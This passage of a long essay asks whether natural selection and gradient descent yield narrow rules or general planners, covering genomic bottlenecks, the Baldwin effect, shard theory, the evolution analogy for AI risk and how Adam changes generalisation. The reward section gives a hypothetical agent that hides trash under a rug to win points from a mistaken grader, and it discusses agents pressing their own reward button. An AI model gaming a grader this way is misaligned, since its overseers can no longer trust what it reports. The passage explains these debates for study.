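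The second term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, including mutation and genes that bias their own inheritance. In mice, a cluster of genes called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it, so males pass it to far more than half their young even though it harms the animal. Natural selection's feedback is therefore not purely one score per organism, since a gene can also spread by outcompeting other genes in the same body.

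The equation is an identity and predicts nothing until someone supplies the covariance, but it helps to make the argument from lifetimes precise. Suppose that the number of offspring is a sum of contributions from many situations, *w* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … Then

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*b*₁, *z*) + Cov(*b*₂, *z*) + …

Selection depends on a trait's total benefit over a lifetime, just as a batch's correction is an average over its passages, so a skill that helps a little in each of a hundred situations counts the same as a trick that helps a hundred times as much in one. But a rat has to survive every winter and every encounter with a cat, so a change that is fatal in one common situation fails however useful it is elsewhere. A whole lifetime is therefore a good test for fatal gaps in an animal's behavior, but a large enough set of rules can pass it as well as a planner can.

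### Information gained per generation

Selection also supplies limited information. If one in eight young survives to breed, and survival depends entirely on genes, selection has picked one option out of eight, which is three bits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 1995) derives an upper bound of typically a few bits per generation for everything a species' genes express, and a small fraction of a bit for any one part of the body. By this bound, the brain has gained at most 5 kilobytes of design information since humans and chimpanzees separated, or 40,000 bits over perhaps 300,000 generations.

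MacKay (2003), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, reached a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In the model, a genome has *G* sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. A population that relies on mutation alone gains about one good site per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √*G*. With 10,000 sites set at random, genomes average 5,000 good sites with a standard deviation of 50. The better half of the population averages about 5,040, so one round of selection gains about 40. This raises the frequency of the good variant at each site from 50% to only 50.4%, and recombination then recreates most of the variety needed for the next round.

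The general limit is looser than Worden's. *Accumulation and Maintenance of Information in Evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves that information accumulates no faster than the population size times the cost of selection, whatever the pattern of mutation and recombination. Worden's figure is therefore best read as an estimate under one set of assumptions. He inferred from it that if genetic information takes a lot of selection to accumulate, and surroundings keep changing, a simple modular brain is fitter than a patchwork of special-purpose adaptations. That inference does not depend on the exact figure. This argument for generality rests on the small amount of feedback, and it would apply even if each life were quite uniform.

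### Species that remained bundles of rules

Every species gets feedback through survival and reproduction, and most have not become general planners. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) asks why people compare the two processes so often, and one commenter replied by describing how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. Turning its flagella one way makes the cell tumble at random, and turning them the other way drives it roughly straight. It spends more time going straight when there is more attractant around. The commenter called this "the entire strategy." In ideal conditions *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, and a year at that rate contains about as many generations as the last 650,000 years of human ancestry, so too few rounds of selection can't be the reason it has no planner.

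Insects are a better test than bacteria, which live short, narrow lives and have no nervous system to build on. Many insects have to find food, mates and shelter and avoid predators in changing weather. Zador (2019) writes in *A critique of pure learning* that most of what insects and other short-lived animals do is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Innate behaviour can be elaborate in mammals too. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents.

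The nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre ran a test on digger wasps that was similar to blocking the rat's corridor. A digger wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. Fabre moved the cricket a short way during the inspection forty times in a row, and each time the wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He also found that wasps from a different colony changed their behaviour after two or three repetitions. People have often retold the first result as proof of mindless routine, usually without mentioning the second, as Keijzer (2013) points out in *The Sphex Story*.

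Some small animals seem to plan within a narrow domain. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) let jumping spiders that hunt other spiders view prey from a perch. Two detours led from the perch, but only one reached the prey. The spiders tended to pick the right one, even though they had to climb down and lose sight of the prey first. They seem to have chosen a route by where it ended, but there is no sign that this ability extends to unrelated problems.

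Simulated evolution can also produce control that depends on context. *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution* describes agents in a grid world that had to reach a feeding area, eat as much as possible and avoid poison. A genetic algorithm evolved the agents' neural networks, some of which developed command neurons that switch an agent between behaviors such as exploring and grazing. This switching resembles the contextual influences of shard theory more than it resembles planning, and selection produced it by scoring whole agents.

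The breadth argument could still hold as a claim about tendencies. Selection may favour planning in every lineage but usually be outweighed by something else, such as the energy a large brain needs. Many of the best problem-solvers, including apes and crows, do have long, varied lives. But they also tend to have large brains and long childhoods, so it is hard to attribute their abilities to the breadth of selection. A long life in varied conditions is also not enough to produce planning, since trees outlive all of these animals and experience many kinds of weather.

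Zador explains when evolution favors learning without mentioning the form of the feedback. One species might perform at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end at the same level, the first wins because more of its young survive and breed sooner. The second can win only if learning eventually makes it perform better than the first, as it might where fruit trees grow in different places for each generation. Planning that depends on a learned map involves the same trade-off.

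### Specialised tools or a general learner

Many evolutionary psychologists think that selection on whole lives should produce specialists. In *Origins of Domain Specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that success means something different in each domain, so one general standard could not guide choices about food, mates and enemies. They add that animals can't learn some consequences in time. The harm from mating with a sibling shows up mainly in the offspring, so an animal that had to discover it by experience would learn too late. Selection can instead favour a rule such as not mating with those one grew up with. Unrestricted planning also faces a rapidly growing number of options, since ten possible actions at each step give a trillion twelve-step plans.

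Their best-known evidence comes from a reasoning puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Most people fail when the rule is abstract. In *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989), Cosmides found that most succeed when the rule concerns someone taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it, and inferred that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats. In *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task* (1995), Sperber, Cara and Girotto got similarly high success with rules unrelated to cheating, by changing which cases the wording made relevant. So the experiment is weaker evidence for a specialised ability than it first appeared.

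Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also replied to CuriousApe11, argues that evolution mostly searches over things like brain architecture and reward functions, and so designs a learning algorithm that runs within a lifetime. He contrasts this view with that of Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, and places Yudkowsky closer to them. He thinks human planning comes largely from learning within a lifetime, while selection's single score shaped the algorithm that does the learning.

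The cortex offers some support. Zador notes that the wiring of visual cortex is similar to that of auditory cortex, as if both were versions of one circuit. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rerouted signals from the eye into the auditory pathway of newborn ferrets, and the grown animals responded to lights presented through that pathway as things they saw. A region that can process another sense's signals can't be entirely specialised in advance. But this result is weak evidence that the rest of the brain, including the parts that produce fear and hunger, is equally flexible.

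*General Evolvable Brains* suggests an intermediate possibility, in which a brain has a very large number of specialised tools and a few simple ways of searching for combinations of them. Selection could then add tools one at a time, each useful by itself, and planning could come from combining them. If that is right, "specialised" and "general" describe different levels of the same brain, and evidence of innate tools doesn't count against a general planner that uses them.

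### The genome as a bottleneck

Hubinger and colleagues' information funnel has a numerical version, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides at two bits each, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under a gigabyte. Zador assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing them all takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Even if every nucleotide described the brain, the genome would be too small to hold that list by a factor of about 600,000.

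Unlike the human genome, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* has room to specify every connection between neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them needs about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The fruit fly is near the point where the genome becomes too small. *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) maps about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Listing the synapses one by one would take roughly 850 million bits, and the fly's genome holds about 360 million.

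In larger brains, then, genes have to specify rules for wiring. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may select for more generic wiring and learning rules, which therefore carry over to new problems. This would explain general learning in humans without appealing to how selection scores them. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) extends the idea and predicts that, across species, animals with smaller genomes relative to their brains' complexity should learn more of their behaviour.

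But compact rules can also produce fixed behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two networks. The larger one did a task, and a much smaller "genomic" network generated its weights. The small network received a binary label for each of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network for a while, adjusted the small one to approximate the resulting weights, used it to produce a new large network, and repeated the cycle.

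Shuvaev and colleagues used a genomic network of 1,973 parameters to generate a network of 636,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits, a 322-fold compression. The generated network got 94% right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network generated with 92-fold compression started at 76% accuracy, compared with 10% for random weights and 89% after full training. But the generated networks didn't learn any faster than ordinary ones. They followed the same learning curve, starting further along it.

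Results on new tasks were mixed. A genomic network trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. One trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. The clearest benefit was for a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that slid along on their backs or tumbled on their heads. Those from the bottleneck ran normally and adapted faster when the experimenters raised gravity by 50%.

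Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both loops because evolutionary search would have been slow. These modest benefits therefore came from the bottleneck and didn't require one score per lifetime. The procedure also passed trained weights back into the genome, which biological inheritance does not do. Experiments with whole-network scores have produced innate skills too. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Stöckl, Lang and Maass used evolution strategies to set the probabilities of connection between cell types and obtained built-in computations and motor control. The compact description did not lead to a general planner in either case.

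*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) supports the robustness of compact encodings. It finds that a strict bottleneck need not reduce performance on two tasks that require memory, and reports the same advantages on both. It also suggests that the bottleneck may encourage networks to learn reusable dynamics, which is closer to what the explanation of human generality needs. However, these results come from two small memory tasks, which are still far from planning.

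Another difficulty is that genome size varies a great deal. The marbled lungfish has a genome over 40 times larger than the human one, so selection could apparently have given humans a larger genome. Zador takes this as a hint that a small genome may be useful in itself. But selection also has to fill a genome with useful information and protect that information from mutation. Worden estimated the total for the brain at about 100 kilobytes, far below the genome's capacity. If that is roughly right, the main limit is the rate at which selection supplies information, and the lungfish is no counterexample. The explanation from genome size would then depend after all on how little information evolution's feedback conveys.

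The genomic bottleneck is also not unique to humans. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, and a genome of similar size. The comparison is rough because most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, but it still shows that a tight bottleneck is not enough to produce human planning.

### Learning and the isolated peak

A general learner has many parts, and selection can improve it only if incomplete versions already help. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed how learning can let selection favor partial solutions that would otherwise have no advantage. They simulated organisms with 20 possible connections, only one arrangement of which was useful. Getting 19 right was worth no more than getting none right. If every connection is fixed at birth, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible genomes, and all but one are equally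 fit, so selection cannot favor any of them until that one appears.

In the simulation, a gene could fix its connection as present or absent, or leave it open. A quarter of the genes in the first generation were correct, a quarter were wrong and half were open. Each of the 1,000 organisms then made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, stopping if it found the right arrangement. Fitness was 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* was the number of unused guesses. Fitter organisms became parents more often, and their genes recombined in the offspring. Offspring did not inherit their parents' guesses. Pope makes the same point about animals, that each generation's learning is lost when it dies and only the balance of inherited traits shifts.

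An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. For the rest, the formula gives these average fitnesses:

| Open genes (all others correct) | Possible settings | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

With learning, each additional correct gene helps an organism succeed sooner, so the isolated fitness peak has a slope around it. About three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, and the chance that at least one of those three finds the target is a little over 40%. Without learning, the population's chance is about 0.1% per generation. Over some tens of generations, wrong genes almost vanished from Hinton and Nowlan's population and correct ones became much more common.

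This is the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could steer evolution without learned skills being inherited. The preprint *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2025) describes it as two optimization loops that act on each other, because how well an animal learns affects its fitness. The organisms in the simulation only guessed and recognised success when they reached it, so they learned but did not plan.

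Nearly half the genes stayed open even after 50 generations. One reason is that going from five open genes to none raises fitness by only about 3%, as the table shows. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, attributes much of the persistence to chance in a small population. Open genes that the first successful organisms happened to carry spread along with the correct ones, and their frequency then drifted.

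Later work has challenged how much learning was needed. Part of the advantage is extra trials, since 1,000 learners can test a million arrangements in a generation while 1,000 fixed organisms test a thousand. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding Up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2015) showed that a standard population-genetics model can solve the supposedly impossible task without any learning. In *The Revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue that the original simulation showed how easily selection favours the ability to learn, but did not show the learned behaviour becoming innate. When they measured this separately, learning made it several orders of magnitude more likely under some settings.

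## Human learning within a lifetime: the shard theory argument

The only feedback Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms received during their lives was whether they had found the right arrangement. A human brain constantly gets feedback from tastes, pains, other people's faces and its own failed predictions, and adjusts its connections in response. If frequent feedback leads to bundles of local rules, people should be bundles of local rules, but they also plan. Shard theory tries to explain how both could be true. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), host Daniel Filan introduced it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

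### From juice to a plan

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions. Most circuits in the brain begin with nearly random connections, so genes don't determine what those circuits will compute. The brain learns to predict what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. It also learns from reward, which simple inborn circuits trigger in response to things like sugar on the tongue.

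The main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby's movements are close to random at first, but one happens to bring the pouch to its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and motor commands that were active just before. These include useful actions, such as reaching towards the pouch, and some that didn't help, such as kicking. Reaching for a visible pouch repeatedly leads to juice, while kicking does so only by chance, so reaching grows stronger. The baby now has a contextual heuristic of grabbing a juice pouch when one is in front of it.

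Next, the baby learns to get into situations where the rule applies. If the pouch is off to one side, turning brings it into view, which triggers the grab and then the reward. The brain therefore strengthens the turn too. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), gives a similar case in which crying brings a lollipop within reach. Meanwhile, by learning to predict what it will see, the baby builds a model of a world in which the pouch still exists when it is out of sight. Its rules can then respond to the belief that there is juice in the kitchen, as well as to the sight of a pouch. Pope and Turner call the resulting cluster of linked rules a juice shard.

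Pope and Turner expect the growing child to acquire a general ability to imagine a series of actions and predict where it leads. The juice shard can use this ability without having a planner of its own. It brings juice to mind in situations where doing so has led to juice before, and it adds weight to any imagined plan that ends in juice. On TurnTrout, Turner likewise describes values as using the world model and a general planning ability to steer a person's choices. If somebody blocks the kitchen door, a child with a juice shard can go round through the garden, even if that route has never led to a reward.

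So shard theory does include a general planner, but its goal depends on context. Udell also expects large shards to become planners and bargain with one another. For example, someone who dislikes their own selfishness might turn down a prestigious law school because they expect life there to make them more selfish. Udell adds that if the bargaining were perfect, the result would resemble maximising a single blended utility function, meaning one consistent ranking of outcomes. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a planner with one overall objective, though it suggests that people are far from being one.

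### How precise is the brain's credit?

The feedback in human learning is frequent, but it may not be detailed. Udell suggests that inborn reward circuits might strengthen every computation that was running in the last 30 seconds but not just before, because genes can't build a circuit complex enough to pick out the thought that led to the reward. A single reward would then apply to everything in that window, and only repetition would separate the useful thoughts from the rest, much as it takes generations of breeding to separate a rat's useful genes from its useless ones. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain computes anything like the separate corrections that gradient descent makes to each parameter. Human learning is therefore a good way to test the effect of frequent feedback, but not of detailed feedback.

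Reward may not be the main source of feedback in human learning. Udell considers it too sparse to train a randomly wired brain by itself and thinks that learning to predict must supply much of the feedback. On this view, a person learns more like a language model that first learns to predict text and then trains on rewards than like a program that learns to solve mazes from food rewards alone.

People can also change what they want without any reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. A related puzzle, which Udell lists as an open problem for shard theory, is that adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and with no new reward or punishment. In both cases reasoning seems to revise goals directly, which credit for recently active thoughts doesn't explain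 very well.

### Does reward become the goal?

A learner could plan with reward itself as its objective, though Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), on TurnTrout, argues against expecting this. When someone eats pizza with friends, the reward strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", because they led to the bite. It would strengthen "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person had been thinking that. The same applies to an agent rewarded for putting away trash. If the room has blue walls, they are also present at every reward, but few people would expect the agent to end up caring about them. Turner sees no more reason to expect it to care about the reward signal. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that aim at it as such.

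The shard theory argument is about which goal an agent will have, and part of it assumes that the agent can plan. Turner expects an intelligent trash-collecting agent not to press its own reward button, because it would predict that pressing the button would change its goals and leave trash lying around. An agent made only of rules could not make that prediction, so it could not refuse for that reason.

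One researcher replied in the essay's comments that a model's lower loss is a strong reason to expect training to produce it. The researcher argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever brings reward will tend to earn more than simply trying to do the task, so gradient descent should gradually favour it. On this view, the system need not start with the idea of seeking reward, just as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to use the meanings of words after starting from random weights. Turner answered that GPT-3's training supplied the right next word every time, while a reinforcement learning agent learns only from what it tries, so an agent that never presses the button never receives an update that favours pressing it.

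The two arguments apply to different cases. Suppose an agent cleans 100 rooms and gets a point for each room where the trash ends up in the can. An agent that wants clean rooms and an agent that wants points can both score 100, so the loss gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Suppose instead that in five rooms the trash won't fit in the can, and the grader mistakenly gives a point for hiding it under the rug. The first agent scores 95 and the second 100. In this case, the lower loss favours the agent that wants points, or at least one that hides trash, provided the agent sometimes tries hiding it.

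In 2023 Turner limited the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with an explicit model, and one of its notes suggests that the deciding factor may be how much of the agent's computation is search. Gwern disagrees, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a program designed to search for the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner conceded that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it.

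The 2022 essay also gives a reason to expect general abilities. If an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, a computation that helps with all of them gets credit on more tasks than a trick that helps only with mazes. Turner raises this as a way reward-seeking might develop, but it applies equally to planning. Frequent credit for local events can therefore build up a general ability, much as natural selection adds up a gene's benefits over the many situations in a life.

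### Selection and the learner it tuned

Pope applies this view of learning to human history in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a feared scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then increased rapidly.

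Pope's explanation has two levels, selection and the learning process that it tunes. Death normally wipes out what an animal learned, but human culture preserves part of it, which gives the next generation better material to learn from. To show how much learning had been going to waste, Pope assumes two brain updates per second and a generation of 20 years, and arrives at about 1.2 billion updates per person per generation. The arithmetic is

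2 × 31,557,600 seconds per year × 20 years = 1,262,304,000

so the figure is right, though 1.3 billion would be closer. Leaving out eight hours of sleep a night reduces it to about 840 million. If culture keeps one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation, while selection makes one. Hence Pope's estimate that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

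The estimate treats one brain update as worth one generation of selection. Pope thinks an update is probably worth more. But most updates teach a child what every other child learns, such as how to walk, and selection acts on a whole population at once, so it can gain more per generation. The rate of two updates per second is also an assumption. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times faster.

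Pope also argues that because human brains changed little in design while human abilities grew rapidly, the breadth of those abilities must have come largely from culture, which kept widening the range of things each brain could learn from. If that is right, people can plan in so many areas partly because they trained on so many, and selection on whole lives explains less than it seems to. Pope sees no similar waste for AI developers to recover, because they spend most of their computation on training the final network. One method that spent 10 to 40 times more computation on an inner learning loop worked about as well with almost none of that computation.

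Ainslie (2024), a psychiatrist writing outside the AI debate, makes a similar division, arguing that because selection is slow, the goals of behaviour have to rest on patterns of reward. Byrnes, in the answer to CuriousApe11, still finds the evolutionary example useful for the modest point that training with a given reward doesn't guarantee a mind that has that reward as its goal. According to another answer to the same question, evolution may become the better comparison if future AI systems do a lot of learning how to learn.

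Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* instead matches training with evolution, because both slowly compress a vast amount of experience, and matches a person's lifetime of learning with what a trained model does while running. A language model can pick up a new rule from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Under this pairing, gradient descent builds an inner learner, as natural selection did, which makes Yudkowsky's comparison somewhat stronger again. Neither pairing fits completely, since people store what they learn by changing their brains, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt.

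### Animal culture and the use of analogies

Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of history in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach by example, a mother's hormones affect her unborn young, and beavers leave dams. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex fire both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it watches another do so, and Kulveit interprets these "mirror neurons" as machinery for copying parents on a large scale. If channels like these were open long before humans appeared, opening them can't have set off the human jump. Mirror neurons are weaker evidence than the other examples because the macaques in which neuroscientists discovered them are poor imitators.

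Kulveit suggests instead that culture became a second evolutionary search, which ran on many brains at once, continued after those brains died, and found things like fire and trade. One commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of the ways animals pass on information can carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of innovation that could arrive suddenly, since it is more like a piece of code than an increase in data. In both Pope's and Kulveit's accounts, human versatility depends heavily on information passed between brains, which scoring individual lives does not capture.

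Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and if it doesn't apply to AI, evolution is no evidence about AI at all. Another critic objected that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison. The critic argued that most people would find it reassuring about AI if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, so what actually happened must give at least a little reason for concern.

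That is true of someone who knows only the outcome, but an event can stop being evidence once we learn its cause. A house fire is some evidence of bad wiring in the street until investigators find that a dropped cigarette started it. Pope's argument has this form, so it works only if we can be confident that we know the cause. Kulveit's doubts about culture therefore weaken it more than the general defence of analogies does.

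### Heritable values

Twin studies raise a different problem, this one for the assumption that people learn their values from crude rewards. These studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average only half of the genetic variants that differ between people. In a meta-analysis covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, Polderman and colleagues (2015) attributed an average of 49% of the differences between people to genes. For political values the figure is about 40%. The upbringing that siblings share usually makes little difference, which is surprising if experience builds values.

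Defenders of shard theory reply that a heritable trait need not be hard-coded. Mathematical skill is heritable, but natural selection almost certainly didn't build a circuit for algebra. Genes may affect the skill by changing how fast someone learns or how a brain region is initially wired. Similarly, genes that make other people's approval more rewarding could shift someone's politics without encoding anything about political parties.

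Heritability also measures how much genes contribute to the differences between people, which doesn't show where a trait comes from. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is low because most differences come from accidents. Similarly, a twin study within one country can't detect the effect of a culture that everyone there shares. The twin evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that family upbringing determines a person's values. It is compatible with a learner whose genes set its rewards and learning speed, which is close to what Pope and Turner propose.

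They go further, though, and argue that genes can't directly wire in something like a fear of death, because the brain has to learn the concept and where it will form in the brain can't be predicted from the genome. Critics answer that genes can build a spine without containing the design of a finished one, because variants that happen to build better spines spread. But unlike a spine, a learned concept may not form in a predictable place. Even if selection can't locate concepts, it can instil some fairly specific values through rules based on simple cues, such as the rule against mating with those one grew up with.

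### From people to AI systems

If people learn from frequent internal feedback and still plan, frequent feedback alone doesn't prevent planners from emerging. Someone who expects gradient descent to produce only local rules could reply that evolution supplied the planning machinery and that learning within a lifetime only gave it things to plan about. The brain has memory systems, connections between the regions that predict and those that choose actions, and loops through which a thought can pass many times before the body moves. If the components needed for search are present from the start, feedback only has to tune them.

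This is a good reply to anyone who treats humans as proof that gradient descent will build search from nothing, but making it means conceding that years of frequent credit leave planning machinery working. Frequent credit does seem to produce habits as well. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, as they should if they were acting on the expected result. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Both groups received the same kind of feedback, so the amount of practice on one narrow task turned a goal-directed action into something like a rule.

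It is unclear how much of the machinery is inborn. Worden's 5 kilobytes of design since the split from chimpanzees could enlarge some regions or adjust a learning rule, but they leave little room for a new, elaborate planner, so most of the machinery would have to be older than humans or learned. AI developers also supply some machinery. A transformer contains no planner when training begins, but it reads back the words it has just written, and this loop can run for thousands of steps. Human brains can't show whether gradient descent would turn such a loop into planning, because every human brain starts with the older machinery.

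### The evolution analogy in 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares again compare AI training with evolution. They argue that the human love of ice cream would have been hard to predict from selection for reproduction, and that a trained AI's preferences will be just as hard to predict. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with a version of the two-level argument. They liken natural selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. Gradient descent trains the network directly, so they expect it to shape behaviour much more predictably.

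Their example is a person who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, and who will very probably come to agree. This shows that people absorb the opinions around them, but it is weaker evidence about how they behave. Medieval church councils condemned usury repeatedly, which suggests that the condemnations did not stop it. Readers also objected to Barnett and colleagues' demand for evidence from existing systems, arguing that some dangers may appear only in much more capable ones.

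*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another response to the book, compares training to breeding. Breeders choose the traits they want, as AI developers do, and people who make this comparison tend to be more hopeful about the outcome. One of them argued that humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly in all the situations humans now face, although this might fail if their abilities far exceeded those of humans today. But a breeder still judges whole animals and waits a generation for the result. Breeding differs from natural selection in what it rewards, but its feedback is just as infrequent and coarse, so anyone who finds the comparison reassuring is relying on the choice of what to reward rather than on the form of the feedback.

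In 2026 another critic argued that there was now so much direct evidence about trained AI systems that comparisons with evolution no longer added anything. The critic accepted only the weakest lesson, that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. A commenter responded with a version of the argument that doesn't mention evolution, saying that knowing a network achieves a low loss doesn't tell us how it does so or, therefore, what it will do in new situations. Little of the exchange was about whether trained systems would plan. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that capable ones will, and Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute what those systems would want.

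## Networks that learn arithmetic and regression: memorised rules or a general method

A network can get every sum in its training data right by storing the answers or by learning to add. Researchers can investigate which of these gradient descent favours by training small networks on arithmetic and then examining how they compute their answers.

### What averaging over a batch rewards

Given a batch of *n* examples, gradient descent computes a gradient for each example and moves the weights against the average:

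θ ← θ − α · (1/*n*)(*g*₁ + … + *g*_n)

Suppose changing one weight would help each of *n* training examples by 1, while changing another would help only one example by 1. The average benefit is 1 for the first weight and 1/*n* for the second, so with *n* = 1,000, gradient descent moves the first weight 1,000 times as far. Training on one example at a time makes little difference, since in a full pass the first weight is updated 1,000 times and the second once.

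Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed this as the reason networks generalise even when they have enough parameters to memorise everything. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate it with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has a private feature, and all four share another one. The private features alone are enough to fit the data perfectly, but gradient descent, starting from zero weights, gives the shared feature a weight of 0.8 and each private feature a weight of 0.2. On a new example, whose private feature the model has never seen, the shared feature produces 80% of the correct output. With 1,000 training examples, the same calculation gives 99.9%.

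Chatterjee also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by shuffling some of the labels. A correctly labelled 7 shares a lot with other 7s, while a 7 labelled as a 2 mostly has to be learned individually. The network eventually fitted all the labels but, as predicted, learned the correct ones faster. This advantage doesn't last throughout training. Once a network has fitted the common patterns, their gradients shrink and the few remaining examples dominate the average gradient. According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), Chatterjee and Zielinski themselves called the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "complicated".

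Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* (ICLR 2026). They propose that gradients shared between examples lead to solutions that generalise, and use this to explain how circuits (parts of a network that carry out identifiable computations) emerge during training.

The batch argument applies the argument from lifetimes to training, with training examples replacing the situations in an animal's life. It counts against the claim that separate corrections produce narrow rules, because each weight's correction already sums its effects across the whole batch. But averaging strengthens whatever helps often, which can include simple rules such as "two odd numbers have an even sum", which applies to a quarter of all additions. The argument is also limited to components that already exist in weak form.

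### How much Adam weakens the effect

Developers train most language models with Adam or a close variant, not with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore change more at each step than they otherwise would.

How much this matters depends on the batch size. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, show that when Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, it behaves almost like a method that looks only at the sign of each gradient. Both weights in the example then move equally far, and the thousandfold advantage disappears. When Adam sees one example at a time and has a long memory, its movement over a full pass is roughly proportional to

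(average gradient) / √(sum of the squared gradients of the separate examples)

This is 1/√*n* for the shared weight and 1/*n* for the single-example weight, so the advantage is √*n*, or about 32 to 1 for 1,000 examples. Treating each batch as one large example extends the calculation to sizes in between.

| Training method, 1,000 examples | Advantage of the shared weight |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1,000 to 1 |
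| Adam, one example per step | About 32 to 1 |
| Adam, 100 examples per step | About 3 to 1 |
| Adam, all examples at every step | None |

Losing this advantage can be harmful. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a problem in which one feature always gives the right label, two others are constant, and the rest each belong to a single training example. Adam gave equal-sized weights to all the features that appeared in training. On new examples the two constant features outweighed the informative one, so the model gave every example the same label. Plain gradient descent made no errors. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, similarly prove that Adam makes a small image network memorise noise when batches are large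 and learn the shared feature when they are small. In their tests on photographs, errors on new images rose sharply above a certain batch size, although they note that some modern image networks train well with large batches.

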